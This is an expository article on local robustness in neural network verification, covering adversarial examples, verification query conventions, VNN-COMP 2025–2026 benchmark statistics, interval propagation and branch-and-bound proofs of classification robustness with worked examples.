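# Local robustness in neural network verification, and its Lipschitz and strong classification variants

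## Background: networks, distances and verification queries

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a neural network does on every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs can't cover it. Most of these statements are that the network's output stays acceptable for all inputs close to a given one, such as a photograph with a known label. They are called local robustness properties, and they differ in what counts as acceptable. The network may have to give the same class, change its output only a little, or keep its confidence in the right class high. Stating these properties exactly requires defining what a network computes, what "close" means, and what a verifier checks.

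### From numbers to a class

Here, a neural network is a function that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. For an image, the n numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so n is 784. CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n is 3,072.

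The network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives about the smallest possible example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). A unit is active when its ReLU receives a positive number, which it passes on unchanged. Otherwise it outputs 0. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it reduces to a single linear formula within any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off.

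A classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score (the argmax). The margin is the winning score minus the highest score of any other class. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) uses the same difference for a fixed class K, namely K's score minus the highest score of any other class. This difference is positive exactly when the network's answer is K, so one can look for an input that changes the answer by minimising the difference and checking whether it reaches zero.

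Scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

confidence in class i = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(yₘ))

The results are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest confidence. With two classes, the winner's confidence depends only on the margin M and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−M)). With more classes, it also depends on the other classes' scores. For example, a lead of 0.8 gives the winner a confidence of about 0.69 against a single rival, but about 0.20 against nine equal rivals. The word "confidence" here means only the output of this formula, which need not match how often the network is right.

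### Nearby inputs

The L∞, L2 and L1 distances between two inputs are all computed from the differences between their corresponding coordinates. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute difference, the L2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The ε-ball around an input x₀ contains every x whose distance from x₀ is at most ε. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. In higher dimensions, the L∞ ball is a hypercube.

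In an L∞ ball around an image, all the pixels may change at once and independently, but none by more than ε. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight of the original steps. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language in which people write such properties, also requires every pixel in the altered image to stay between 0 and 1. This cuts off part of the ball when a pixel in the original image is within ε of 0 or 1.

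A radius is meaningful only when the distance is specified. A corner of an L∞ ball of radius ε in n dimensions is ε√n from the centre in L2. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that is about 1.74, or roughly 55 times ε. Distances are also chosen partly for convenience. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that L∞ and L1 are common because they lead to linear constraints. For instance, an L∞ ball is defined by a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate.

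Closeness matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong class and searched for the smallest L2 change that would make the network output that class. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was barely visible. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that networks also tend to give these wrong answers with high confidence.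 The problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker may change them by up to 8/255 in L∞.

### Verification queries

A verification query is the question of whether the output N(x) of a network N satisfies a condition Q for every input x that satisfies a condition P. Together, P and Q form the specification. For local robustness, P requires x to lie in the ε-ball around a chosen input, while Q depends on the version of the property. A single counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, is enough to refute the property.

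Anderson and colleagues work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2x + 1). The scores for its two classes, 0 and 1, are

y₀ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 and y₁ = −h₁ + h₂ + 2.

Let P be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and let Q require that class 1 has the higher score. Throughout this range h₁ is 0, so y₁ exceeds y₀ by 1 and the property holds. If P is instead −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, the property fails. Every x from 4/3 to 2 is a counterexample, because the two scores are equal at 4/3 and class 0 has the higher score after that. At x = 2, for example, the scores are 8 for class 0 and 6 for class 1.

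Many papers and tools use the opposite convention, in which Q describes the undesired output. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), for example, ask in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* whether some input satisfies both P and Q. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) and VNN-LIB, the standard file format for queries, follow the same convention. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the second version of the format an exact mathematical meaning, in which a query is satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true. A solver's answer "SAT" therefore means that a counterexample exists, and "UNSAT" means that the property is proved, so a reader who doesn't know the convention could misread a results table. The two forms are equivalent, because a desired property Q holds for every input satisfying P exactly when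 no input satisfies P and violates Q.

### Soundness, completeness and certified accuracy

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Definitions of completeness vary slightly. Liu and colleagues require that a complete verifier never return "unknown" and never report a false violation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires that it report that a property holds whenever it does, and notes that other papers use the terms differently. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, require a counterexample whenever one exists. For a sound verifier with unlimited time, these definitions are nearly equivalent.

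The small network above shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose the verifier tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. For x between −1 and 1, it computes that h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 3, so y₀ lies between 1 and 4 and y₁ between 2 and 5. Both ranges are correct, but they overlap, so the verifier cannot rule out that class 0 has the higher score. It has to return "unknown" for a property that is true, because the separate bounds don't record that both scores contain the same h₂ and rise and fall together. Methods that track such dependencies can prove more properties but need more computation.

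Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recall, so no known method is fast in every case. Every tool therefore works under a time limit, and even a complete verifier leaves some queries unanswered. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

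A verifier can also be sound on paper but unsound as a program, because of rounding or ordinary bugs. Roy and colleagues point out that solvers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, so a proof about the real-number version may not hold for the deployed one. Their standard lets whoever writes a query accept that risk by declaring the numbers "real". The competition's organisers rerun every submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment, and its input must satisfy P exactly. In 2026 eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave 1 such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94 and Agate gave 955. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer partly blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

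A query concerns one input, so to describe a whole network, researchers pose the same query for each input in a test set. They report the certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated ε. The definition includes correctness because a robustness proof establishes only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues observe that if the network is confidently wrong, the proof shows that it stays confidently wrong in the whole neighbourhood. Some papers therefore report two figures. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes the certified rate, which counts every input proved robust, from "verified robust accuracy", which means the same as certified accuracy.

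Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a stronger attack might find adversarial examples that the first one missed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats accuracy under attack as never lower than certified accuracy.

The gap between the bounds can be wide enough to matter. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks trained to be provably robust at ε = 2/255. Each was tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

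| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Queries that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, because an input doesn't count as certified if the verifier leaves its query unfinished. The narrower network has clearly higher certified accuracy, but if every unfinished query concerned a robust input, its true robust accuracy would be 72.62% and the wider network's would be 74.61%.

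### A running example

A network with two inputs is enough to compare the versions of local robustness by hand. Call the inputs x1 and x2. There are two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and two classes, A and B, with the scores

yA = h1 + h2 and yB = 1.2.

A constant score for B is artificial, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The reference input is (1, 0), where both hidden units equal 1, so yA = 2 and yB = 1.2. The network classifies this input as A with a margin of 0.8, and its confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69.

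Now take the L∞ ball of radius ε = 0.25 around (1, 0). It is the square

0.75 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.25, −0.25 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.25,

and these bounds are the condition P. Within the square, x1 + x2 is never less than 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The smallest value of x1 − x2 is also 0.5, at x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25. Both hidden units therefore stay active throughout the ball, and each ReLU passes its input on unchanged. Adding them gives yA = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2). The x2 terms cancel, and everywhere in the ball yA = 2·x1.

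## How the field came to centre on local robustness

Researchers were verifying neural networks before anyone had described adversarial examples, and the first properties they checked did not concern small changes to a known input. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) dates the first attempts to the early 2000s, says that applications in avionics motivated most of them, and calls the work of Pulina and Tacchella seminal.

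Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, checked whether a network's output stays between two fixed limits for every input in its domain. Their case study was a network that estimates the position of an industrial robot arm from its joint angles. They replaced the network's smooth activation function with interval bounds, which left a set of linear constraints that an existing solver could handle. When the solver returned a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, they tightened the bounds and tried again. This line of work reached only networks with at most about 20 hidden units. Their specification's P covers the whole domain and its Q is an interval, so it has no data point, label or ε.

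### From adversarial examples to a formal query

The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 gave verification a new purpose. In the paper that reported them, Szegedy and colleagues also took a first step towards guaranteeing robustness. For each layer of an image classifier, they computed a bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. A ReLU never magnifies a difference, so multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a Lipschitz constant K for the whole network. They pointed out that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds don't show that any exist. The bounds they found were large, so they didn't guarantee robustness.

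Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016) defined local robustness in its current form in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. A network is robust at an input x₀ if it assigns the same class to every point in the L∞ ball of radius ε around x₀. They wanted to find the smallest radius at which this fails, and they summarised it over a dataset by the fraction of inputs whose radius falls below a threshold and the average radius among those inputs. Computing the radius exactly took too much computation, so they searched only the region where every ReLU behaves as it does at x₀. The network is linear in that region, so a linear program can do the search. The search misses adversarial examples outside the region, so the estimated radius can be too large and doesn't prove that the network is robust.

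Two papers from 2017 presented methods for proving properties of neural networks. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues called a network safe at an input if no manipulation from a chosen set changes the class within a chosen region. They searched the region exhaustively, layer by layer, so their guarantee holds for the manipulations the user listed. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs exactly. They also proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Reluplex could answer queries about networks with 300 hidden units, more than ten times as many as Pulina and Tacchella's approach could handle.

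### Aircraft advice: properties that people could write down

The best-known properties in the Reluplex paper concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and are not robustness properties. The system's networks take five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. They score five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

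These inputs have physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a set of situations and know what the advice should be. One property covers every case in which the other aircraft is at least about 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more and the angles take any value. In all these cases, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit. An engineer can judge whether this requirement is sensible without a recorded flight or a label. No comparable list of bounds on 3,072 pixel values defines the set of photographs that show a cat.

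Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check local robustness at five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network. The algorithm could handle both kinds of property from the start, so its limits can't explain why the field came to prefer robustness.

Researchers still test verifiers on ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues describe ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 queries. Verifiers originally took between seconds and days per query, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

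### Counting the competition's benchmarks

The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the annual competition, are one measure of how dominant local robustness has become. Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, each of which is a set of related queries. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and otherwise goes to an extended track. The 2026 regular track has 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The benchmarks fall into six groups based on their proposers' descriptions. The last column of the table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool.

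| Property | Benchmarks | Queries | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class or object throughout a ball around an image | 8 | 975 | 770 (79.0%) |
| Same class throughout another kind of region around a data point | 3 | 1,252 | 1,251 (99.9%) |
| Robustness mixed with other properties | 2 | 182 | 182 (100%) |
| Property specific to an application | 7 | 622 | 620 (99.7%) |
| Artificial test of verifiers | 3 | 192 | 191 (99.5%) |
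| No description published | 1 | 150 | 150 (100%) |

So only a third of the benchmarks, eight in all, test plain ε-ball robustness. One of these eight, which uses the large image network VGGNet16, includes queries that alter a single pixel instead of the whole image. Three more benchmarks use neighbourhoods of a different shape. In MetaRoom, each pixel may vary over the range of values it takes when a camera moves slightly. Another benchmark uses a generative network to produce sheared versions of a handwritten digit. The safeNLP benchmark, which concerns text, represents each reworded version of a sentence as 30 numbers and uses the smallest box containing all the versions.

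If these also count as local robustness, it makes up 11 of the 24 benchmarks but 66% of the queries. The difference comes mostly from safeNLP, which supplies 1,080 queries. Without it, neighbourhoods of data points account for almost exactly half of the remaining queries. The competition's scoring weights every benchmark equally, so the count by benchmark is probably fairer. By that count, local robustness is the largest family but not a majority.

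The seven application-specific benchmarks check a variety of properties. One limits how far a network's proposed solution for a power grid may violate the physical constraints on power flow and voltage. Two concern control systems, where the network must satisfy conditions that guarantee safety or stability. Another, NN4Sys, covers networks used inside computer systems for tasks such as looking up database records, and its queries bound the prediction error or require a larger output for a larger input.

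The 2025 figures are similar. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks over both tracks. Seven use balls around images, three use other regions around data points, and seven have properties specific to an application. The rest are mixed, artificial or undescribed. In the regular track, however, the share of ball robustness benchmarks rose from 3 of 16 in 2025 to 8 of 24 in 2026. Five of the eight benchmarks added to the track are of this kind.

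Almost all the neighbourhood benchmarks require only that the class stays the same, which is classification robustness. The exception is an object detection benchmark, where at least one box must keep identifying the object with a confidence above a preset threshold. This is similar to strong classification robustness. None of the descriptions mentions a Lipschitz bound. Some benchmarks limit a numerical output, but mostly where there are no classes to preserve. For example, a mixed benchmark from Collins Aerospace has networks that estimate the remaining useful life of aircraft parts.

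### Network sizes and solved shares

The next table gives the size of some of these networks and the share of queries that α,β-CROWN settled each year. The first six benchmarks use balls around images and the last five use application-specific properties.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
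| CORA (three small-image datasets) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Power grids | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
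| NN4Sys | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 100% | 95.2% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and the winner settled all 18 of its queries. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet more than a third of their queries remain open. The number of inputs separates the groups of benchmarks better. Five of the seven application-specific benchmarks have at most six inputs, and none has more than 402.

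In 2026 α,β-CROWN left 209 queries without a correct answer, 205 of them in the eight ball benchmarks. In 2025, ball benchmarks accounted for 123 of 124. The competition's remaining room for improvement therefore lies almost entirely in ball robustness, which gives tool developers a reason to keep working on it. This does not prove that robustness is intrinsically harder than other properties, because several proposers deliberately chose hard cases. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, they discarded images that a simple method could already verify. For one of the new benchmarks, they included queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to finish in 1,000 seconds.

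On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while no other tool proved more than 123. This result needs caution because the benchmark leaves out images for which its creators found an adversarial example, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. It may have a better method, but the competition results don't establish that.

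### Counts and judgements in the literature

Claims that robustness dominates the research literature are mostly judgements by people who know the field. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call it the most discussed property so far. Their survey covers 39 works, but it doesn't show what share of all verification papers concern robustness, because they selected works whose main contribution is robustness verification. They also write that research on verifying deep networks began with adversarial robustness, which is roughly right if "deep" excludes shallow networks like Pulina and Tacchella's.

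*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) argues that "the field remains primarily centered on robustness properties", while acknowledging work on fairness, on meaningful changes such as rotating an image, and on formally grounded explanations of a network's answers. The proposers of cersyve, a competition benchmark on safe control, likewise say that most existing benchmarks consider only small regions around data samples or part of the space of possible inputs. The competition figures support a weaker claim, since local robustness is the most common type of property but many of the other benchmarks are not about robustness. These figures may also understate the share of published papers that deal with local robustness, because competition organisers have reason to seek variety and researchers writing a single paper do not.

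### Why this property and not another

Alberti and colleagues attribute the emphasis on local robustness to the inputs of modern networks. They argue that for images and text, it is often impractical or impossible to write down what the network should do, whereas local robustness is always well defined. The competition fits this explanation well. Nearly all of its image and text classifiers come with neighbourhoods of data points, while application-specific properties appear where the inputs are speeds, angles, loads or database keys. The Collins Aerospace benchmark lies in between, with 400 to 800 inputs from sensor readings over time. Some of its properties have the form "if the inputs are in these ranges, the remaining life must be in this range", but its robustness and monotonicity properties use regions around points from a test set.

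However, two benchmarks show that physical specifications are possible for image networks if a generative network is attached in front. In one of them, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has five inputs with a usable meaning, and the property is that the estimate must be close to the true distance. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so its value depends on how realistic those pictures are.

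Another reason is that local robustness queries are easy to produce. Once someone picks a distance and an ε, every labelled image in a test set yields a query. One benchmark for 2026 was built by running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, which gave 60,000 queries with no hand-written requirements. ACAS Xu, by contrast, has had the same ten properties since 2017. Labelled data also let researchers report certified accuracy, a single figure they can compare across networks and methods. Some critics object that a collection of data points is a poor specification.

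The query also suits the available solvers, because the L∞ ball and the requirement that no other class scores higher can both be written as linear conditions. Small balls help further, because many hidden units then stay active or inactive throughout the ball, as both units do in the running example, and a verifier can treat these stable units as linear. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with fewer stable units, which makes the same property harder to verify. Although robustness queries are easy to pose, they can still be hard to answer, and nearly all of the competition's unsolved queries are of this type.

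Meng and colleagues attribute the popularity of the L∞ distance in verification to the fast gradient sign method, an early attack from Goodfellow and colleagues that changes every pixel by the same amount ε. Researchers adopted the attack's measure of size for verification, which lets them compare accuracy under attack with certified accuracy at the same ε, but this measure has little to do with which changes occur in practice.

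### How the file format shaped the questions

The competition has used VNN-LIB since its second edition in 2021. Alberti and colleagues say that the format's designers made it for a community focused on local robustness, and that the format reflects this focus. In their account, a specification can only combine linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network. Users therefore can't specify that two networks agree, or compare one network's outputs on two inputs, as monotonicity and many fairness conditions require. The files also grow with the network, so people find them hard to write and read.

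Their formula makes the old format look slightly narrower than it was in practice, since the competition also allowed alternatives ("this or that") in both the input and the output conditions. ACAS Xu fits the format without difficulty. But the organisers share the main complaint: Ladner and colleagues call the first version insufficiently expressive. (One of them, Julien Girard-Satabin, is also an author of the CAISAR paper.)

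Better evidence comes from the proposers who had to work around the format. The power-grid constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not support, so the proposers built the calculation of the violations into the network. In another benchmark, the permitted output depends on the input. Its proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output layer, where the specification could refer to it. The NN4Sys proposers replaced a tree of several small networks with one larger network that they trained for the purpose, so the verifier no longer examines the system that someone would deploy.

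The robustness query had its present form by 2016 or 2017, and the competition did not start until 2020, so the format can't be the original cause of the focus on local robustness. More plausibly, the format made an existing habit easier to continue, because a robustness benchmark needed no such workarounds.

CAISAR is a platform meant to address this problem. Users write a property in a richer language, and the program translates it into queries for nine existing verifiers. One published example involves no data point. It requires the first outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 on every input of five numbers between 0 and 1. CAISAR automatically builds part of the specification into the networks, much as the power-grid researchers did by hand, and the verifiers need no changes. If this works widely, the field has been limited less by what verifiers can decide than by which properties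 users could express.

The paper raises a further difficulty that affects robustness queries too. Programs often rescale an input before passing it to a network, and VNN-LIB contains no record of this step. An ε of 0.01 means something different on the original brightness values than on the rescaled ones, so a proof can be correct but apply to the wrong ball. The paper calls for the specification to include such transformations.

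Their argument for a broader field also supports their own tool, and the habit of focusing on local robustness persists in their examples. The other published specification concerns two networks in sequence, which the old format couldn't express directly, but it still requires that the class stays the same when each input in a dataset changes by at most 0.01.

The newer VNN-LIB 2.0 format permits several networks and non-linear operations. In 2026, every benchmark in the regular track came with a version in this format, and four new benchmarks exist only in it. The organisers had not yet published descriptions of these four, but their titles refer to non-linear cruise control, monotonic and "isomorphic" versions of ACAS Xu, and a multimodal network. α,β-CROWN settled all 200 of their queries, so the strongest verifier can already handle queries that the old format did not allow. However,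 only two to five of the thirteen tools got any results on each benchmark. All four were in the extended track because fewer than half of the teams had voted for them.

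## The case for keeping the class fixed: classification robustness

Classification robustness (CR) requires a network to give the same class to every input in an ε-ball. Write N(x)ᵢ for the score of class i at an input x, and c for the class that the network has to give. CR holds around x₀ if, for every x within ε of x₀ and every class i other than c,

N(x)_c > N(x)ᵢ.

With this strict inequality, a tie counts as a failure. The Vehicle tutorial uses the same convention, while *No Soundness in the Real World* accepts ties.

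### Which class has to stay fixed

The required class c differs between papers. The Vehicle tutorial and *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* use the true label of x₀. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) uses the class that the network assigns to x₀. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) also defines "arbitrary" CR, which requires only that the network assign the same class, whichever it is, to every point in the ball.

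Arbitrary CR is logically equivalent to CR for the network's own class. The ball contains x₀, so if one class has the highest score everywhere in the ball, it must be the class at x₀. Wurm separates the two because a computer can't always determine the class at x₀. With some smooth activation functions, it may be unable to calculate the scores exactly or compare them. For a ReLU network with rational weights, running the network once on x₀ determines the class.

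Only the true-label version of CR counts a stable wrong answer as a failure. In the running example, the network gives class A at (1, 0) and, as the calculation below proves, everywhere in the ball of radius 0.25. If the correct label is B, CR still holds for the network's own class because the answer is stable, but it fails for the true label, and the centre of the ball is a counterexample.

All the versions agree on correctly classified inputs, so the choice between them matters more for less accurate networks. It hardly matters for the MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained to 99.4% accuracy. They also trained networks to 84% accuracy at recognising frost in pictures of Mars. With these networks, up to 16% of test images could count as robust under Le and Cao's definition but not under the true-label one.

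Which version is appropriate depends on the purpose. Once a network is in use, new inputs have no labels, so one can only check robustness against the network's own class. Certified accuracy, however, needs the true label. For training, Casadio and colleagues argue in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that a robustness penalty should refer to the network's current output. Their training loss is a weighted sum of a standard accuracy term and a robustness term. If the robustness term refers to the true label, it also rewards accuracy, and the weights no longer control the balance between the two. But finding the network's current class requires the argmax, which gives training no useful gradient, and they count this against classification robustness as a training target. Methods that train for certified accuracy use the true label anyway. Mixing accuracy and robustness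 is less of a problem for them, because certified accuracy rewards both.

### What speaks for CR

Once the user has chosen a distance, CR needs only one number, ε. The other versions of local robustness need a second number, such as a limit on how far the scores may move, and it is hard to judge what that number should be. ε is easier to interpret, because a person can look at altered images and see whether the change is harmless. The rest of the specification comes from the dataset's labels.

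CR also concerns the part of the output that people usually act on, the predicted class. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten changes neither its predicted classes nor whether it satisfies CR. But CR doesn't distinguish between a class that leads by 0.001 and one that leads by 10.

If the network classifies x₀ correctly, the counterexamples to CR are exactly the adversarial examples of size at most ε. Attacks therefore search for the same counterexamples that verifiers try to rule out, and if an attack succeeds, there is no need to attempt a proof.

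Finally, the classification robustness condition is linear in the scores, and a verifier can leave out softmax. Once the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the search for a counterexample in an L∞ or L1 ball is a linear program. Wurm uses this to show that a counterexample in such a ball always has a short certificate consisting of the active units and a class that outscores the original one. The argument fails for L2 because a finite set of linear constraints can't describe an L2 ball.

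One objection to requiring a fixed class, raised by Casadio and colleagues, is that a dataset may contain "uncertain" images, for which a small change should ideally change the class.

### How a verifier proves it

A counterexample to CR is an input x in the ball for which another class scores at least as high as the required class c, so that N(x)ᵢ ≥ N(x)_c for some i ≠ c. MNIST has ten classes, so Vehicle turns each image into nine queries, one for each other class. Another way to verify CR is to minimise each difference N(x)_c − N(x)ᵢ over the ball and check that every minimum is positive.

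The differences are linear in the scores, so a verifier can build them into the network's last layer, which can make a proof easier. In the small network from Anderson and colleagues, separate bounds on the two scores overlapped for x between −1 and 1, although class 1 always had the higher score. When the scores are subtracted, h₂ cancels, leaving y₁ − y₀ = 1 − 3h₁. Since h₁ is 0 throughout that range, the difference is 1, and even the simplest kind of bound proves the property.

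That simplest kind is interval propagation, also called interval bound propagation or IBP. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. At a linear layer, it finds the lower bound of each output by using whichever bound of each input makes that output smallest, and the upper bound by using whichever makes it largest. At a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both bounds. In the running example, x1 lies between 0.75 and 1.25 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The ReLU leaves these positive bounds unchanged, so h1 and h2 also lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and their sum yA lies between 1 and 3.

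Class B's score is always 1.2, so these bounds don't prove that A wins. But A does win throughout the ball, because yA equals 2·x1, which ranges from 1.5 to 2.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.3, and CR holds. Interval propagation gives too low a minimum because it ignores the fact that h1 and h2 share x2. It combines the smallest h1, which occurs at x2 = −0.25, with the smallest h2, which occurs at x2 = 0.25, and no input has both values of x2.

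Interval propagation is therefore sound but incomplete. Other incomplete methods keep more information. For example, a method that stores each quantity as a linear expression in the inputs would prove this property, because the x2 terms cancel. These methods must also approximate when some ReLUs may be either active or inactive, as can happen in larger networks.

When a fast method fails, verifiers usually turn to branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter, and tries again. In the running example, one cut is enough. If x2 lies between −0.25 and 0, then x1 + x2 is at least 0.5 and x1 − x2 is at least 0.75, so yA is at least 1.25, which exceeds 1.2. The other half, with x2 between 0 and 0.25, gives the same bound by symmetry. The two halves cover the ball, so these bounds prove CR. The choice of cut can matter a good deal. Cutting the range of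 x1 in half would not have worked, because the half with the smaller values still gives a lower bound of 1.

For larger networks, verifiers more often split on a ReLU, treating the cases where it is active and inactive separately. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, work through a small example. Their fast verifier returns a positive number if it has proved the property. On the original problem it returns −2.1 and a suspected counterexample. Running the real network on that input shows that it is a false alarm, so they split on a ReLU. Both parts also produce false alarms, and splitting them gives four smaller problems. The verifier proves the property for two of these and raises another false alarm on the third. On the fourth it finds a real counterexample, which disproves the property for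 the original problem.

Each split can double the number of subproblems, so a complete answer may take too long. Zhang and colleagues first search the subproblems that look most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was up to 80 times faster than existing approaches. The gain comes mainly when a counterexample exists, since a proof has to cover every subproblem whatever the order.

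Using a complete verifier can raise the reported certified accuracy considerably. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list results from both kinds of verifier for a published CIFAR-10 network. At ε = 2/255, its certified accuracy is 51.35% with an incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. For a network trained by the same method for ε = 8/255, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%, so the extra computation adds only 0.8 percentage points.

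### Training for certified accuracy

Ordinary networks usually have low certified accuracy, so researchers train networks specifically for it. Ideally, they would minimise the worst-case loss, the largest at any input in the ball, but computing it exactly is as hard as verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes two substitutes. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which can't exceed the worst-case loss. Certified training uses a loss computed from bounds on the score differences, which can't fall below it. Adversarially trained networks tend to be more accurate but harder to verify than networks trained purely on bounds.

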